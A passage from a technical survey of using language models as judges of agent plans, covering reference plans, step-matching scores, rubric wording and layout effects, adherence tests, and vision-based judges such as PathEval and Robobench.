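Without a reference, Gemini 3 Pro's false positive rate rose from 14% to 31%. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since Gemini without a reference still agreed with people more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with one. The judge that agrees with people most often can still pass more bad plans than another judge. Gemini passed more of them than GPT-5 did, though it rejected fewer good ones.

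The benefit may be somewhat smaller than measured, because some of the extra agreement could come from the judge and the annotators relying on the same reference. The annotators evidently had the references, since they also sorted the correct answers by whether the answers followed the reference.

Even with a reference, Gemini was slightly lenient. It passed 445 of the 720 answers, 32 more than people did. The gap was widest for the weakest planner, InternVL3.5-30B. People marked 31.7% of its answers correct, while Gemini marked 40.0% correct.

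Sun and colleagues also tested whether the judge's criticisms help agents finish tasks. A model wrote a plan, Gemini compared it with hidden information about the right solution, and the model revised the plan using Gemini's description of the errors. The researchers forbade Gemini to reveal the solution. On 200 customer service and technical support tasks from τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents, the average reward rose by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's scores rose much more. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of plans judged correct went from 43.0% to 83.5%, while the reward went from 0.62 to 0.69.

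### Does a reference penalise valid alternatives?

The main objection to using a reference is that the judge may reject a good plan merely for being different, as the shelf example from PlannerArena illustrated. To prevent this, the prompt in the *Agent Planning Benchmark* tells the judge to check whether the plan would solve the task, not whether it resembles the reference. A different approach counts as a logic error only if it has a flaw, such as a step that needs a result the agent doesn't have yet.

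To see whether the instruction worked, Sun and colleagues looked at 54 answers that differed from the reference and 213 that followed it. People had marked all of these answers correct, so every disagreement with people is a correct answer that the judge rejected.

| Judge | Different from the reference | Same approach as the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 of 54 rejected (7.4%) | 4 of 213 rejected (1.9%) |
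| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 54 rejected (5.6%) | 9 of 213 rejected (4.2%) |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 54 rejected (3.7%) | 21 of 213 rejected (9.9%) |

Gemini rejected different answers more often, which fits the objection, but each group had only four mistakes, so the difference could be chance. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. The earlier comparison is stronger evidence against the objection, because Gemini rejected 42 good plans without the reference and 12 with it. The reference seems to have helped the judge recognise good plans more often than it misled the judge.

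This result depends on good references and on a prompt that allows alternatives. At least two people checked every complete-plan case in the benchmark. The COIN dataset's shelf plan, with its repeated step, would be a much worse reference. A single reference also covers far fewer of the good answers in an open-ended task, such as planning a holiday, than in a task with a fixed set of tools.

### Matching steps one by one

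A judge can also compare two plans step by step and turn the matches into a score. This makes the score easier to check, because a reader can see which steps the judge matched. The calculation uses three measures:

- precision: the share of the new plan's steps that match a reference step
- recall: the share of the reference plan's steps that the new plan covers
- F1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high

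Suppose the task is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. The reference plan has five steps: take the mug, go to the sink, wash the mug, go to the coffee machine, put the mug in. The new plan has six: go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, dry the mug, go to the coffee machine, put the mug in.

The plans share four steps. Precision is 4/6, or 0.67, because going to the countertop and drying the mug have no match. Recall is 4/5, or 0.80, because washing the mug is missing. F1 is 2 × 4 / (6 + 5), or 0.73.

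*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) uses this method for plans that answer business questions about customer calls by combining database queries, searches of call transcripts and a model that summarises the results. It converts F1 into seven ratings, from "Extremely Good" above 95% to "Extremely Bad" at 30% or below. The mug plan's score of 0.73 would be "Acceptable", although the plan puts a dirty mug in the machine. A plan that included the washing but left out the walk to the sink could get the same score, and most people could follow it without trouble. F1 counts every step equally, so leaving out an essential step lowers the score as much as leaving out a trivial one.

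F1 also ignores the order of steps, so a plan with the right five steps in reverse would still score 1. Nathan and colleagues reduce this problem by having the judge separately check which steps depend on which earlier results.

Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave ratings close to those of human annotators, with an average F1 of 0.92 across the seven ratings. (This F1 measures agreement on the ratings, not the overlap between steps.) But the researchers measured this agreement on the 80 questions they had set aside for tuning the judge, so agreement on new questions may be lower.

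### When the steps do not line up

The mug example assumes that a step either matches or doesn't. In practice, one writer's single step is often another writer's three. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* deals with this by having the judge put each step of a human plan into one of four categories, using what amounts to a decision tree:

1. If nothing in the model's plan covers the human step, it is missing.
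2. If the model's plan covers only part of what the step is for, it is partial.
3. If several model steps together cover it, it is decomposed.
4. If exactly one model step has the same purpose, and doesn't add a new requirement about order, it is a perfect match.

The judge then labels any leftover steps in the model's plan as unmatched. A human step that asks for Audis made between 1992 and 2015 only partially matches a model step that filters for cars made before 2015. The human step "Add the highest rated activity to your wish list" is decomposed if the model selects the top result in one step and then adds it to the list in another.

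The study used 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5 nano wrote plans in ordinary language and in PDDL, a formal language that states what must be true before and after each action. GPT-5 nano also did the matching. The agent then tried to carry out each plan and, if it got stuck, could revise the plan once.

| | Ordinary language, first plan | After revision | PDDL, first plan | After revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
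| Human steps: perfect match | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps: partial | 5.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Human steps: decomposed | 29.5% | 33.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Human steps: missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Model steps: unmatched | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

Recall for the first ordinary-language plans is 60.6% if only perfect matches count and 95.8% if partial and decomposed steps count too. A study that reports a single recall figure therefore needs to explain how it treats decomposed steps. The human plans had about three steps on average and the ordinary-language plans had five or six, so many of the differences were in the level of detail.

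Revised plans matched the human plans less well, but the agent completed more of their subgoals and more of the tasks. By then it had seen the website and could plan around what was there. Part of the drop in matching may also come from how the plans were revised. If the agent decided that its first plan was worth saving, it was prompted to list only the remaining steps. A judge comparing that list with the full human plan could then mark finished steps as missing. Adding the completed steps back before matching would avoid this.

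The 86% agreement with people mentioned earlier from this study is for the judge's final verdict on whether a run succeeded. The judge may be less reliable at matching steps, which is harder because there are more categories and more room for reasonable disagreement.

### Two formats, two winners

Nathan and colleagues also had the judge rate each plan on seven criteria, such as whether each step uses a suitable tool and whether the plan would fully answer the question, and combined the ratings into a weighted total out of 100. The judge was still given a reference plan. On the validation questions, the judge's ranking of the plans was closer to people's rankings when each criterion had its own prompt than when one prompt covered all seven.

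The two methods produced very different rankings of the 14 models that wrote the plans, even though the same model was the judge in both. With the standard planning prompt, o3-mini came first on step matching, with 49.75% of its plans in the top two ratings, but thirteenth on the weighted total, with 74.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first on the weighted total, with 83.3, but joint seventh on step matching, with 19.8% of its plans in the top two ratings. o3-mini's total was low partly because it lost many points for formatting and for failing to use both databases and transcripts when a question needed them.

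Both methods had agreed well with people in validation, so agreement alone doesn't show which one to trust, but the results of carrying out the plans might. In a smaller test with 200 questions, the researchers carried out the human-approved reference plans and a set of model-written plans, and another model judged the final answers. The reference plans had a win rate of 58.7%, compared with 42.75% for answering without a plan and 33.3% for the model-written plans. This supports using the human-approved plans as references, but it doesn't settle which scoring method is better. That would require carrying out plans from o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same questions and comparing how often their answers were right.

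## Writing the judge's instructions and testing whether it follows them

A judge's score depends on its instructions as well as on the plan. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) treat one model with two rubrics as two different measuring instruments. In their example of a bad rubric, the judge only has to decide whether an answer is helpful, factual and clear. With that rubric, it may give a high score to a fluent answer that promises a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days.

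Better instructions may not help, either because the judge doesn't follow them or because it follows them but still disagrees with people, since the criteria are badly chosen. Many studies of judge prompts measure only agreement with people, so their results don't show which problem occurred.

### How much detail helps

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tried three prompts of increasing detail. The shortest asked for a score from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The second also named one criterion, such as "logicality". The third also defined the criterion and described what earns each score, from 1 for a story full of absurdities to 5 for one that makes complete sense.

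They compared these prompts with perplexity, a measure that needs no instructions about quality. It captures how unpredictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ))

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave each one, based on the task and the text so far. Low perplexity counts as high quality. If a judge does little more than reward text that resembles its training data, perplexity should match people's judgments about as well as the judge's scores do.

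The eight datasets contained summaries, conversations, stories and answers to problems, with human ratings on 34 criteria. None contained plans, and the closest was Roscoe, in which annotators had checked step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems for faults such as a missing step. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Perplexity | Score only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
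| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roscoe (reasoning steps) | 0.159 | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
| TheNextChapter (stories) | 0.275 | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
| TopicalChat (conversations) | 0.189 | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.408 | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |

The full rubric helped with reasoning steps and stories but made little difference for conversations and summaries. Perplexity beat every prompt on the summaries. Across all the criteria about text quality, its correlation with human judgments was 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompting. On the reasoning steps, which come from Roscoe, it did much worse than any prompt. Roscoe is probably the better guide for plans, since a plan with a missing step can still be ordinary English, and perplexity is unlikely to reveal the omission.

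The benefit also varied by model. Across the six models that received all three prompts, naming the criterion raised the correlation by 0.037 on average, and the full rubric added another 0.017. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation rose from 0.414 to 0.468 when the prompt named the criterion, and only to 0.469 with the full rubric. Llama 3 8B gained more from the rubric (0.294 to 0.352), while Phi-3 did worse with it (0.367 to 0.334). For logical correctness, the choice of model mattered far more than these differences in wording. GPT-4's correlation was 0.68, while Llama 3 70B's was 0.34. Every model except GPT-4 gave mostly high scores to wrong solutions.

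GPT-4 Turbo may have gained so little from the full rubric because it already applied much the same standard as the annotators, or because it ignored the rubric's descriptions. Distinguishing these explanations requires a rubric with an instruction to do something the judge wouldn't do by default. The test at the end of this section uses such a rubric.

### Checking one criterion at a time

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Two benchmarks from 2026 test newer models, and they test adherence more directly by asking whether a text meets one stated criterion. Both use balanced accuracy:

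balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

The first fraction is the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met, and the second is the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. A judge that marks every criterion as met scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 such questions about models' answers to detailed instructions. GPT-4o scored 84.41% on the easy subset and 55.97% on the hard one. On the hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.65%, GPT-5.1 scored 72.28% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.04%.

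The hard subset contains only criteria on which four strong judges disagreed even when they considered each one separately, so GPT-4o's 56% doesn't represent its accuracy on ordinary criteria. The labels are also imperfect. They are answers on which two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, agreed, so o3's top score of 84.81% is hard to interpret. People who checked 160 questions from both subsets agreed with 85% of the labels.

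*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used human labels throughout and got more encouraging results. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 questions about research reports and the activity logs of coding agents. The best judges were about as accurate as individual human annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on the reports, where annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the logs, where annotators averaged 90.5%.

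This holds for well-specified criteria. Peng and colleagues had removed vague ones, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date to check it against. The judges still made mistakes, either accepting partial evidence as enough or adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In the coding logs, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory, which is a clear failure to follow the prompt.

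Accuracy also depends on how many criteria the judge has to consider at once. Pan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1:

| | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| Reasons, then verdict | 70.4% | 82.2% |

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, showed the same pattern. Separate calls probably help less on ordinary criteria, because the benchmark kept only criteria that judges had disputed when they saw the whole list. It therefore contains unusually many cases that are difficult in that format.

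RuVerBench doesn't have this problem. In its tests, grouping several criteria in one call made little consistent difference for research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens (words or word fragments). For coding logs, which averaged about 49,000, grouping four or five criteria lowered every model's score, often by more than ten points. Most plans are far shorter than either, so grouping may lower scores less. Separate prompts did help Nathan and colleagues' judge of contact-centre plans, though. They also make it easier to see which criterion a plan failed, but ten criteria need ten calls.

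Different judges also gave closer overall results when they checked each criterion in a separate call and gave reasons. In one comparison by Pan and colleagues, three judges checked the same answers. When they checked the whole list in one call without giving reasons, the share of criteria they judged as met ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate calls and reasons, it ranged from 62% to 74%.

Some criteria need a particular model. On questions about the order of items, which matters a great deal in plans, GPT-4o was right 61.3% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 94.7%. Repeating a call and taking the majority verdict also helps a little. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the gain came within three to five votes, and more votes couldn't correct a mistake the judge made every time.

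### How wording and layout change the scores

Peng and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the judge to pass a criterion only if the text met it explicitly and completely. On coding logs, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5. A more flexible wording that allowed equivalent phrasing lowered the scores of five of the six models.

They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The two largest gains fit that conclusion, but the strict sentence also lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, by 9.2 points. The test used a fifth of the benchmark, which would include only about 30 unmet criteria from coding logs, so changing the verdict on one of them could move the overall score by nearly two points. The safest conclusion is that "be strict" can help one judge and harm another, so it needs testing on each judge.

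The layout of the prompt also affects scores. While working on a financial assistant, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) noticed that adding one example of an answer worth 4 points changed the judge's scores for unrelated answers. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they tested three features of the prompt: the order of the score descriptions, the labels for the scores, and the score attached to a reference answer. The table shows how many of 2,780 scores changed from those given with a rubric that ran from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer.

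| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions run from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A as labels | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals as labels | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer labelled 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

In the first four rows, the rubric had the same content and only its presentation changed. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which should remove most random variation between runs. When GPT-4o's scores changed, they usually moved by about one point, and its rank correlation with people hardly changed (0.567 with the usual order and 0.584 with the reversed one). A new layout can therefore move many plans across a pass mark while barely changing the judge's correlation with people. It makes sense to settle on a layout before choosing the pass mark, and to compare only scores from the same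 layout.

Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional layouts, such as descending order or letter grades. Their results don't support using the same layout for every judge. Roman numerals raised GPT-4o's rank correlation on all four of their datasets but lowered Qwen3-8B's on all four.

The last row of the table mixes two effects, because the judge received both a good answer to compare with and the score of 5 attached to it. Li and colleagues also tried references written to deserve scores from 1 to 4. Several judges then tended to give scores close to the reference's score. References labelled 5 did not have this effect, and accuracy with them was at or near its highest. Because the quality of the reference changed along with its label, a cleaner test would keep the same reference and change only the score. Until someone runs that test, the best choice for a judge of plans is a reference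 plan that deserves the top score.

### A plan-quality prompt, rule by rule

The plan-quality prompt by Oota and colleagues, which the first section introduced, contains several rules that each guard against a particular mistake.

| Rule | Mistake it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Use only the goal, the tools and the plan | Rewarding a poor plan because the agent got lucky |
| Take the first section labelled as a plan | Scoring a later revision in place of the original |
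| Report when there is no plan | Inventing a plan and scoring the invention |
| Do not infer missing steps from the agent's actions | Crediting the plan with a step that the agent added later |
| List only flaws in the written plan | Blaming the plan for a mistake in carrying it out |
| Refer to the relevant step where possible | Making vague criticisms that nobody can check |

If the mug plan leaves out the washing but the agent washes the mug anyway, a judge that sees the agent's actions might assume the plan included washing and give it full marks. Withholding the actions protects against this better than the written rule does, because the judge can't use information it doesn't have. The rule is still useful as a backup if part of the agent's log ends up in the prompt by accident.

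However, the rule forbids the judge from filling in steps based on the agent's actions but not based on common sense, so the judge could still take "go to sink" to mean that someone will wash the mug. The instruction "Give credit only for actions that the plan states" would close this gap.

Oota and colleagues also use a separate call, with its own prompt, to score how closely the agent followed the plan. That judge does see the agent's actions, and its instructions explain that an agent can follow a poor plan faithfully. Keeping the calls separate makes one answer less likely to influence the other.

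The weakest part of the prompt is the single final score, because the judge has no rule for combining the six criteria. Two plans can each get a 2 for different reasons, and only the written explanation shows those reasons. Some criteria also overlap, so an unnecessary step can count against a plan under both step structure and efficiency. The study's human check covered its rule-based checker, so it provides no evidence about how well this prompt works.

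### Turning "rate this plan from 1 to 5" into a rubric

According to Roy and colleagues, a criterion should measure one behaviour, contain no contradictions, rely only on information the judge has, describe high and low scores concretely, and make clear when it applies. "Rate this plan from 1 to 5" fails most of these requirements. It doesn't name a behaviour, and two judges could reasonably mean different things by a 3.

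The following invented rubric is for judging plans to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. The judge also receives a list of the objects in the kitchen.

| Criterion | Pass if | Fail if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaning | A step says to clean the mug | The plan only goes to the sink |
| Placement | A step puts the mug in the coffee machine | The plan only goes to the machine |
| Order | Each written step comes after any written step it depends on | The mug goes into the machine before the cleaning step |
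| Objects | Every object in the plan is on the list | The plan uses a dishwasher that isn't on the list |
| Length | The plan has six steps or fewer | The plan has more than six steps |

The instructions around the table should be short:

- Judge only the written plan, and give credit only for actions that it states.
- For each criterion, quote the relevant step or report that there is none, then answer pass or fail.
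- If a step is missing, count this only under the criterion that requires it.
- Ignore spelling, tone and level of detail.

The third instruction prevents one flaw from counting several times. Without it, a judge could fail a plan on both cleaning and order for the same missing washing step. The developer's program, not the judge, should then combine the verdicts. The program might accept only plans that pass the first four criteria and use length to choose between them, so a short, tidy plan that leaves the mug dirty would be rejected.

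The first two criteria need rewriting for each goal, while the other three can stay much the same. The six-step limit is somewhat arbitrary, but a user might set such a limit, and it will be useful in the adherence test below.

Roy and colleagues recommend repairs such as adding specific prohibitions and limiting the score a text can get if it has a serious flaw. They tested such repairs on general answers that another model had written to score well while violating the purpose of a criterion. The share of these answers that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement between judges barely changed. Careful wording therefore reduces undeserved high scores but doesn't eliminate them.

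### Testing adherence by changing one criterion

A test of whether a judge follows its rubric should change one criterion so that the correct verdict changes while the plan stays the same. If the test uses only a sensible rubric, the judge could reach the right verdicts from its own general preferences.

The original six-step mug plan passes all five criteria. If the length limit drops from six steps to five and nothing else in the prompt changes, only the length verdict should change. The table shows two invented judges that fail this test in different ways.

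| Criterion | Before the change | Correct after | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Placement | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Order | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| Objects | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Length | Pass | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |

Judge A ignored the new limit. Judge B applied it but also failed the plan on order, although the order hadn't changed. A limit on the number of steps works well for this test because the correct answer is certain and the judge can't get it from a general sense of what makes a good plan. Outside the test, a program should count the steps rather than the judge.

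One plan isn't enough to judge a judge. A fuller test could use 40 plans and change each of the five criteria in turn, always so that the correct verdict flips. The cleaning criterion could require drying instead, for example, or the list of objects could lose the sink. This gives 200 verdicts that should change and 800 that should not. Two figures then summarise the result:

response rate = verdicts that changed correctly / verdicts that should change

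spillover rate = other verdicts that changed / other verdicts

Suppose edits to the judge's prompt should change 200 verdicts and leave 800 others the same. If 170 of the 200 change correctly and 56 of the 800 also change, the response rate is 85% and the spillover rate is 7%. Some verdicts may change even when the prompt doesn't, so the original prompt needs a second run for comparison. If 2% of verdicts change on that run, the edits account for only about five percentage points of the spillover.

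If each criterion is judged in a separate call, editing one can't affect the verdicts on the others, so measuring the spillover rate isn't useful. The test should change the plan instead. Deleting "clean the mug" should change only the cleaning verdict, and rewriting the plan in blunt language should change no verdicts. If the response rate is low in a shared prompt, it is worth trying separate calls or having the judge quote the relevant step before giving its verdict.

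For pairwise judges, the best test cases are pairs in which each plan is better on a different criterion. One plan might take four steps but leave out the washing, while the other takes nine and includes it. The judge should choose the first plan when asked about length and the second when asked about cleaning. A judge that picks the same plan both times is probably relying on an overall impression. The same test works for multimodal judges, where one plan could use only objects visible in a photograph of the kitchen but put the steps in the wrong order, while the other has the right order but relies on a dishwasher that isn't in the photograph.

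## Judging plans that depend on images, maps or a physical scene

Most of the judges described so far take only text as input. To judge a robot's plan or a delivery route, a model also has to interpret an image of a room or a map, and it can fail at any of three stages: identifying which properties of the plan matter, detecting those properties in the image, and combining them into a verdict. To compare routes for a large truck, for example, the judge has to identify sharp turns as a problem, count them on each route and weigh them against the other relevant properties. We can't tell from a wrong verdict alone which stage failed.

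### PathEval: choosing the better of two paths

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models as Evaluators in Path Planning* (Aghzal, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduces PathEval, a test that helps to separate these stages. The judge sees two paths through the same map of obstacles and picks the one that better suits a written scenario. The 15 scenarios include a truck in heavy traffic, a firefighting robot that should cover as much ground as possible, and a vehicle in a war zone that should stay close to walls.

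A planning program generated the paths, so the researchers could calculate seven properties of each one exactly. These are its length; its smallest, largest and average clearance (distance from obstacles); the number of turns sharper than 90 degrees; the sharpest turn; and the sum of all changes in direction. They kept only pairs of paths that differed clearly on at least one property relevant to the scenario.

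The models judged 1,050 test pairs in several ways. The table shows their accuracy with two-dimensional maps. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Map only | Map and measurements | Measurements only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| InternVL2-40B | 50.6% | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50.1% | 52.4% | 51.4% |

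GPT-4o was the only one of the nine models tested that did clearly better than chance from the map alone. Adding the measurements as text raised its accuracy by almost 20 points, so its main problem was reading the map. It did slightly better still with the measurements and no map. LLaVA-NeXT-7B stayed near chance even with the measurements, so better visual perception alone would not have fixed its poor accuracy.

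People can do the task from the map, although not perfectly. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the study, chose correctly for 73% to 90% of 30 sampled flat maps, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With three-dimensional views, the annotators' accuracy fell to between 60% and 76%.

### Which stage failed

To test the first stage, Aghzal and colleagues asked the models which properties mattered in each scenario. The models succeeded at least 92% of the time, but they only had to name one relevant property, so a model that listed all seven would have passed.

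GPT-4o's results for individual scenarios show that this stage can fail too. One scenario describes a wide combine harvester whose driver has trouble seeing obstacles, but doesn't explicitly include the requirement that the path stay away from them. The measurements didn't help GPT-4o there. It also did badly on the firefighting scenario, where it tended to choose the shorter path although the robot was supposed to cover more ground. The researchers think it was relying on the usual preference for short routes.

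Faulty labels are another possible explanation for the firefighting result. In the study's example, path 2 stays farther from the walls and is slightly longer, so it should suit the firefighting robot better, but the printed answer is path 1. The war-zone answer in the same example also appears to be reversed. This may be only a misprint, and GPT-4o's 89.4% accuracy when working from measurements suggests that most of the labels are correct.

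For the second stage, the researchers asked GPT-4o which path in a pair had the lower value on a single property. They used the ordinary test pairs and extra sets of 50 pairs with much larger differences.

| Property | Ordinary test pairs | Largest differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest clearance | 46% | 86% |
| Average clearance | 53% | 73% |
| Largest clearance | 44% | 50% |
| Path length | 58% | 94% |
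| Total change in direction | 74% | 90% |
| Sharpest turn | 71% | 94% |
| Number of sharp turns | 76% | 60% |

GPT-4o could judge roughly how much a path turned but not how close it came to a wall, which is often what matters for safety. Its comparisons were usually more accurate when the paths differed more. Sharp turns were an exception, possibly because a bigger difference in the number of turns also meant more turns to count.

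GPT-4o made frequent errors even in a very simple scene with one rectangular obstacle. It identified the closer of two points 77% of the time, the closer of two straight lines 64%, and the closer of two curves 59%.

### Choosing "Path 1" 98% of the time

A judge has to choose a path even when it can't tell the two apart. LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose "Path 1" for 1,028 of the 1,050 pairs, and for 1,041 after the researchers swapped the paths. Running each pair in both orders, as described earlier for pairwise comparison, would have turned nearly all of its verdicts into ties.

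An explanation that mentions details of the image is poor evidence that the judge detected them. In one truck example, path 1 has four sharp turns and path 2 has one. LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose path 1 and wrote that the truck would have to make only one 90-degree turn there, compared with two on path 2. GPT-4o also chose path 1 and wrote that it had fewer sharp turns.

GPT-4o was also biased, though less severely. It chose path 2 for 772 pairs, but path 2 was correct for only 520. Even if all 278 of its "Path 1" answers were right, its accuracy was at most (278 + 520) / 1,050, or 76%.

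Replacing "Path 1" and "Path 2" with random names reduced LLaVA-NeXT-7B's bias, making its choices much more even (580 to 470), but its accuracy stayed close to chance.

### What fine-tuning fixed

Aghzal and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on the other 13,500 pairs in PathEval. After 50 passes through the data, its accuracy from maps alone was 52%, or 51% when training could also change the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into lists of numbers. When the researchers included the measurements in training and testing, accuracy reached 96%. The model could therefore learn the rules for choosing a path, but not how to extract the relevant facts from the map.

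A memorisation test suggests that the vision encoder is the cause. The researchers trained the model on just 50 examples, which it should have been able to memorise, but it got only 72% of them right. When they added random text to each example, it got all of them right. The text contained no information about the paths, but it made each example unique, so the model had probably been confusing maps that looked nearly the same to it.

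They also trained several vision encoders to recognise whether two maps were identical, which raised accuracy from roughly 50% to between 72% and 78%. They therefore recommend adapting the encoder to the task before using it in a judge. They didn't test a judge with an adapted encoder, so it isn't known whether this would improve its verdicts.

### Newer models see more, but not everything

These models date from 2024, and later ones do better on related tests. *Robobench* includes multiple-choice questions about scenes, robots and mistakes. The table compares GPT-4o with two newer models and with people.

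| Questions about | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception overall | 45.4% | 56.2% | 67.3% | 74.3% |
| Where objects are relative to each other | 49.5% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 70.9% |
| The robot's viewpoint | 39.1% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 79.1% |
| Where to touch, move or stand | 44.4% | 46.4% | 85.7% | 82.6% |
| Mistakes in a plan | 57.6% | 66.0% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
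| Mistakes in carrying it out | 31.8% | 26.5% | 25.2% | 47.3% |

The row on mistakes in a plan is closest to what a plan judge does. The researchers inserted a wrong object, a missing step, a wrong order or a wrong condition into correct plans, and Gemini 3.1 Pro diagnosed the mistakes as well as people did. These models haven't improved at diagnosing failed movements, such as a gripper in the right place but at the wrong angle. A judge can therefore be good enough to review a robot's plan but unable to explain from the images why the robot failed.

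The choice of model can matter a great deal in crowded scenes. In *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (2026), a model only has to report where the objects are, and a program does the planning. With 100 blocks in the scene, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 98.9% of the placements and open-weight models about 10%. The researchers caution that they didn't vary object size separately from object count, so the weaker models may have struggled as much with the blocks' small size as with their number.

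### Robobench: simulating a plan step by step

The judge of robot plans in *Robobench*, mentioned in the first section, also receives a dependency graph drawn up by people, along with the photograph of the scene and the reference plan. The graph has an arrow from each action to any action that must come later, so it shows which steps can change places. The judge then works through four stages:

1. It lists the objects in the photograph, where they are and what limits the robot's actions.
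2. It finds the milestones in the reference plan, meaning changes to objects such as an open drawer or an apple on a plate.
3. It uses the graph to decide which milestones must come before others.
4. It goes through the new plan one action at a time, checks whether each action is possible, updates its description of the scene and records the milestones reached.

A milestone counts only if it stays true for as long as later actions need it. The judge also matches the plan's actions to those in the reference, and the two results make up the final score:

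action score = 10 × matched reference actions / all reference actions

completion score = 10 × milestones reached / all milestones

final score = (action score + completion score) / 20

The action and completion scores are rounded down to whole numbers.

Suppose an apple is in a closed drawer and the robot has to put it on a plate. The reference plan is to open the drawer, pick up the apple and put it on the plate, and the milestones are an open drawer and an apple on the plate. A new plan has the same three actions but opens the drawer last. All three actions match, so the action score is 10. In the simulation, the robot can't pick up the apple, but it does open the drawer at the end. If the judge counts that milestone, the completion score is 5 and the final score is 15/20, or 0.75, although the apple never leaves the drawer.

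The simulation reveals the mistake, but the average partly hides it. A developer deciding whether to run a plan should therefore require it to reach all the milestones that make up the goal.

### How reliable the simulation is

The researchers had four judge models from three companies score the same 200 plans with three prompts. The table gives the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences between scores come mostly from the plans rather than the judges.

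| Prompt | Matching actions | Overall plan completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic instructions | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Detailed scoring rules, no simulation | 0.939 | 0.900 |
| Step-by-step simulation | 0.948 | 0.854 |

The simulation prompt gave the most consistent results for matching actions, which doesn't require simulation, and the least consistent for completion, which does. The differences are small, and they give no reason to think that simulating the plan makes judges agree more.

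These figures also describe the average of four judges, and most developers use one. The reliability of a single judge, R₁, follows from the reliability of the four-judge average, R₄:

R₁ = R₄ / (4 − 3R₄)

For the simulation prompt, this gives about 0.82 for matching actions and 0.59 for completion. Changing the judge could therefore change many completion scores.

The simulation's correlation with human judgments was 0.83, compared with 0.73 for an earlier method in which a model rated plans on general criteria. The human judges also had the dependency graph, so some of the agreement may come from shared reference material.

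Mistakes in the reference actions affect the scores. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the reference actions for 30 tasks, Claude's average score as a planner fell from 70.3 to 61.7 out of 100, while Gemini's fell only from 79.7 to 78.6. Deleting 10% of the reference actions raised GPT-5's score from 66.6 to 74.8, because its plans had fewer milestones to reach.

The most worrying result is that GPT-5.4 did well on the main planning tasks without seeing the scene. It scored 73.7 without images and 70.9 with them, while people scored 54.5. High planning scores evidently don't require sight, although the perception questions do, since GPT-5.4 scored just 27.1% on them without images.

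Many instructions probably contain enough information to work out most of the plan without the image. When the instruction stated the goal, the image barely changed the score (74.9 without it and 74.6 with it). When the goal was implicit, as in "I'm thirsty", the image raised the score from 38.5 to 50.8. The judge may also have overlooked conflicts between the plan and the photograph. Either way, a high score on these tasks is weak evidence that a plan suits the room in the photograph.

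### Judging feasibility and results from pictures

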